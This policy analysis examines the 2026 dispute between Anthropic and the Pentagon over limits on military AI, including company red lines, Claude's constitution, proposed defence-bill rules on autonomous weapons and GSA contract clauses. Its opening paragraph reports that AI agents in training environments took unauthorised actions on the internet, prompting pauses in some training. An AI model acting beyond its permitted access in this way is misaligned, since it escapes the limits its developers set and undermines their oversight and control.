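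Around the start of September, Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had already done the same. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

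These pauses weaken the claim that Anthropic dropped its promise because it never intended to stop. Nothing suggests that a military customer caused either of them. But the pauses do not restore the old promise, which tied Anthropic to a published condition for resuming training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic has shown that it is willing to hold a model back, but its policy now requires this only in rare circumstances.

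The non-binding Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic finished the February goal on testing its safeguards in October, almost three months early. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could reach them, so its early success is little evidence of how it will handle a goal that would delay a product.

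### OpenAI's red lines and later changes

The dispute helped lead OpenAI to set red lines for military work. OpenAI approached the Pentagon the day after the ultimatum and published its three red lines three days later, with a direct comparison to Anthropic. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. The surveillance clause followed on 2 March, after staff and users protested.

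OpenAI's third red line, against systems such as social credit scoring, mostly applied an existing rule to a military customer. Since October 2025, the company's general usage policy had barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review.

Revenue explains why OpenAI wanted the contract, but competition for staff and users better explains why it advertised limits on it, because both groups had just watched Anthropic refuse. OpenAI may have already settled on its red lines during its own talks about classified work, in which case the dispute only led it to publish them. Drafts dated before 24 February would show whether it had.

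A red line in an announcement is also easier to change than a contract, because OpenAI can edit its website without another party's agreement. The Pentagon planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, where OpenAI expected to discuss new AI abilities and privacy. The group could lead to shared written limits, but OpenAI described it only as a forum for dialogue.

The dispute seems to have done little to strengthen written commitments at other companies. Google's April contract mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Google did not restore the list of AI applications it would not pursue, which it had removed from its principles in 2025. xAI, which had already accepted all lawful uses of Grok, does not appear to have published red lines like OpenAI's.

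### Claude's constitution and the government models

In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses in training Claude. The document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model trained this way might object to some kinds of mass surveillance even if no contract clause prohibited them.

Anthropic wrote that its constitution applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company told Time that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) concludes from these statements that the constitution does not govern the military's models.

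That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because "wouldn't necessarily" means Anthropic could be training Claude Gov on the same text, an edited version or something else. But Abiri is right that the constitution gives the public no assurance about military models, and that the limits in the February dispute came from the contract.

The Pentagon dispute probably did not create this exemption, because Anthropic had offered Claude Gov, a separate product with fewer refusals, since June 2025. The uncertainty also weakens Emil Michael's complaint that the constitution could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons, because the complaint assumes that Anthropic trained the military's models on the constitution.

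The new Risk Reports may leave a similar gap. They must cover publicly deployed models and some models Anthropic uses internally, but it is unclear whether a model sold only to government agencies belongs to either group.

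## Who should set the limits: companies, the executive or Congress

A company can rewrite its own safety commitments, as Google and Anthropic both did, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, but only Congress can make a rule that binds them both. When the dispute over Claude began, no known federal law specifically addressed autonomous weapons, and Congress had not clearly stopped agencies from buying Americans' personal data. Anthropic and the Pentagon were therefore using a contract to settle questions that Congress had left open.

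### The case for the executive

Elected leaders are accountable for the use of force in ways that AI companies are not. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the department's budget, and an officer who gives an unlawful order can face a court martial. Nobody outside Anthropic chose its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Emil Michael presumably had this difference in mind when he called it "not democratic" for the company to limit military use of Claude.

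This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise. A company that may forbid one lawful use may forbid others, and its next owners may have different views. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would object if a supplier stopped the army from using its model to defend an ally because the supplier had a large market in the attacking country.

The argument against letting companies set the limits also becomes stronger as more of them refuse. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another. But the Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted the leading companies to refuse the same uses together. If they had succeeded, a few executives would in effect have made national policy on autonomous weapons, perhaps good policy, without voters having a say.

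A company's rule may also be cruder in practice than a government's because the company has less experience of combat. Anthropic's limit, read literally, would require a ship's crew to approve each shot, but a crew facing dozens of incoming drones may not have time. An officer whose software includes models from several companies would also have to remember what each company forbids.

The best reply is that elected leaders command the military because they are accountable, but this does not oblige anyone to sell to them. When Anthropic declined to allow two uses of its AI, the president and his officers kept all their powers and could turn to other suppliers.

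Accountability is also weakest where Anthropic's limits matter most. Voters cannot punish a secretary for a classified surveillance programme they have never heard of. The executive's own lawyers usually decide whether such a programme is legal, and judges tend to defer on national security. If the executive alone sets the limits, it will be judging its own use of the technology.

Commanders can plan around a limit they know about in advance, particularly if they have a second model ready. Defences like those in the ship example generally do not run on a large language model, which makes the example less worrying.

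The executive's case therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it does not show that the supplier must accept every lawful use.

### The case for companies

The developer of a model has usually seen it fail in ways a customer has not. Amodei relied on this knowledge in his emails to Michael. A helicopter maker that knows its rotor cracks above a certain weight should state a maximum load, and a customer would be foolish to call that limit interference.

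But the argument that models are unreliable supports only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one that keeps a model from choosing whom to kill. It is a much poorer reason to ban mass surveillance, since a model that analysed everyone's movements without error would threaten privacy more than one that made mistakes. The argument also weakens as models improve.

Companies can also point out that sellers normally set terms. Software comes with a licence, and Microsoft relied on its terms of service when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. The Pentagon can reply that a missile manufacturer does not choose the targets. Claude resembles both software and missiles in this respect, because Anthropic sells it to banks and programmers as well as to the military. The comparison settles little beyond the point that a buyer and a seller who cannot agree are normally free to stop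 doing business.

The companies' best argument is that the law lags behind what AI makes easy. A new model can remove the practical obstacles to mass surveillance within months, while Congress may need years to respond. Until then, the company that sells the model may be the only party that both understands the change and can refuse to take part in it.

However, Congress may leave a gap in the law deliberately. Its members have known for years that agencies buy personal data, and the press has reported on it repeatedly. A company that forbids the practice may therefore be overriding a political choice. That objection would be stronger if Congress had debated AI analysis of the data and voted to allow it. The lack of a ban could just as easily mean that the two chambers could not agree.

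The more damaging reply is that the companies are unreliable too. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons after seven years. Anthropic could not see whether military users kept to its limits, and the Pentagon replaced it when it refused to drop those limits. Directors also have to consider revenue, rivals and the risk of a designation. Even people who trust Anthropic's current leaders would be unwise to depend on a company's promise to protect the public's rights.

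A government can use a company's expertise without letting the company make the decision. For example, it could require suppliers to disclose known failures and leave the judgement to independent testers. A Senate bill from October 2026 takes a step in this direction by directing the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Voluntary guidance would not impose red lines, but better reporting could give officials and legislators some of the information that only the companies now have.

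### The case for Congress

By May 2026, what the Pentagon could do with an American's purchased location history depended partly on which company's AI model an analyst used. Anthropic forbade bulk analysis and OpenAI's contract barred deliberate tracking, while xAI had accepted all lawful uses. Most of the contract language was secret, and the parties could change it at any time by agreement. This arrangement is hard to defend as a way of protecting a constitutional right.

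A statute would be public and would apply to every supplier. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data, contracts with the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic refused to sign would no longer permit it. No company would then have to refuse that use or risk punishment for refusing. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to set strong limits of this kind in the annual defence bill.

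Critics of this answer can say that Congress is slow and tends to reach agreement by choosing vague words, which executive lawyers then interpret, often in secret. People whose records an agency has searched rarely find out, so they rarely sue. A president may also disregard what Congress wants. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote part of the AI language in this year's defence bill but voted against the bill. He said, "We cannot write them another blank check," and objected to the bill's price and to Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran.

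These are serious weaknesses, but most apply even more to contracts. A secret contract is harder to enforce than a public law, and a supplier's terms of service would hardly stop an executive willing to ignore Congress. A statute also gives judges, inspectors general and reluctant officials something to cite when they refuse. Slowness is the exception, because a company can refuse a use tomorrow, before Congress could ban it.

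Congress therefore has the best claim to set limits that apply to everyone. The executive can choose what to do within them, and a company can decline to go as far as the law allows if it is prepared to lose the customer. Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's decision to buy elsewhere both fit this arrangement, but punishing the company for refusing does not. The arrangement depends on Congress acting, and until it does, a company's limit may be the only one in place.

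### The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons

The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law in which Congress approves defence spending levels and sets Pentagon policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the language came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The draft also took substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

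The draft repeats the directive's vague requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. It must also comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy.

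Senator Kelly's amendment was meant to secure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that it would write the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law. On 5 June, days before the committee acted, Trump had told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. If the directive became law, the Pentagon could not loosen its requirements without Congress.

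O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go further and write that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That seems too strong, because the committee's text would probably allow the swarm of 200 attack drones that Anthropic's limit forbids. Someone would have to watch the drones and be able to stop them, and the software would have to record why it chose each target, but nobody would have to approve each attack.

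Much of the difference comes from the word "responsibility". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer consulted, thought Congress was worried about autonomous systems killing civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Making a commander answerable for a swarm addresses part of that worry by identifying someone to blame afterwards, but it does not ensure that a person looked at the target first. In any case, according to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

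The draft is stronger on testing and learning from mistakes. It would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. That would be a large job for the office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

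The strike on the school in Minab suggests why the repository could matter more than the language on responsibility. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian that the Maven Smart System had relied on old information, since the site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. In his view, people had failed to update a database, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If he is right, a human could have approved the target, accepted full responsibility and still hit the school. A good record of earlier near misses might have exposed the outdated data. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but saw important gaps in how civilians are protected.

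The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, a ban that members of both parties had sought since 2023. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did not involve either ban.

The committee sent the whole defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

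### Proposals on surveillance and on designating American firms

The committee's text handled surveillance less well than weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that it was less specific in protecting people from domestic surveillance than the military AI bills that Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and others had introduced. This is unfortunate because existing law leaves a larger gap on surveillance. On weapons, the Pentagon at least had a review process that Congress could copy into a statute.

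Jurisdiction may be part of the reason. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, while the judiciary and intelligence committees normally handle surveillance law, and a rule on purchased data would affect the FBI and immigration authorities as well as the military. Other committees heard the case for limits. On 4 June, Matthew Guariglia of EFF told a House homeland security subcommittee that governments should not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

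Congress could also prevent a repeat of Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld its use against Anthropic under the broad wording of the 2018 supply-chain act.

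Exempting all American firms would be a mistake, because a foreign spy could work at one of them. A narrower amendment could write Judge Henderson's reading into the act and require evidence of deceptive or subversive conduct. Congress could also require the secretary to show that ordinary purchasing decisions would not solve the problem. No such change had become law by early December.

### The final defence bill

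The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a single text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers before it could become law, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which summarised a South China Morning Post report.

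The final US defence bill gives some idea of what Congress was willing to impose on the administration. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill authorises about $1.14 trillion but does not limit the war with Iran. It also keeps the name "Department of Defense". Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, describes several attempts in the text to restrain Hegseth. Negotiators appear to have agreed more easily on oversight of the war than on limits to it, the stronger measure.

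The bill also includes three acts restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Both parties supported them, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). So Congress can legislate on AI in a single year when the rules mainly restrict sales to a rival country, but restricting the US military's use of AI is politically harder.

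It is not yet clear whether the Senate committee's AI rules survived the negotiations. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on autonomous defences against small drones, how much autonomy unmanned ships must have, and securing the data that AI systems use. None of their section headings mentions human judgment over force, nuclear launch or domestic surveillance, but the rules could be elsewhere in the bill, which has nine divisions, including a separate intelligence act. Early reports led with Iran and chip exports.

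The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can change by itself. If negotiators kept the bill's rules and it becomes law, the Pentagon will no longer be able to abandon human supervision of these weapons by editing the directive.

### Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

In March 2026, while Congress debated military AI, the executive branch, through the General Services Administration (GSA), proposed a standard contract clause that would extend all-lawful-uses terms to civilian agencies. This had serious implications for surveillance, because civilian agencies such as the FBI and the immigration service deal mainly with people inside the United States.

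The GSA revised its draft and asked for comments by 3 August. Robles (2026) writes in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the new version was better but wanted further changes. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles".

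The GSA issued the clause around the start of October through a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing regulations before it has completed formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the text incorporated some public comments and that agencies could use it immediately. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date it took effect. A formal rule could still change the language, although the law firm Wiley described it as final in its alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

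It is unclear whether the October clause kept the all-lawful-uses term from March, which is the most important question for red lines. The GSA revised the text at least twice, so the March draft is a poor guide to what suppliers must now accept.

If the term did survive, it could achieve much of what the president's ban on Anthropic failed to do. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government could not shut the company out of civilian agencies to punish its speech. A term that applies to every supplier would be much harder to attack as retaliation, because no official would have singled anyone out. A company that insisted on its own limits would be unable to sign and would lose the business. With no designation or insult on social media to point to, it would have a weak case in court.

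Such a rule would also decide who sets the limits, without a vote in Congress. Officials would have used the government's buying power to remove private limits before public ones were in place. That order seems backwards, because an all-lawful-uses term is much easier to accept once the law has dealt with the uses that worry people.

### Which of Anthropic's limits has become law

Neither of Anthropic's two limits had become law by 9 December 2026.

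The Senate committee's text has brought the limit on fully autonomous weapons closer to becoming law. But even if Congress enacts all of it, the law will not require a person to decide on each attack, which Anthropic does require.

On mass domestic surveillance, the nearest equivalent is the clause that OpenAI added to its Pentagon contract in March. It applies only to OpenAI, and the company and the Pentagon can remove it without telling anyone. If an office wants to map the movements of a million Americans from purchased data, the clearest rule against doing so is still a contract clause, which its supplier may not have.
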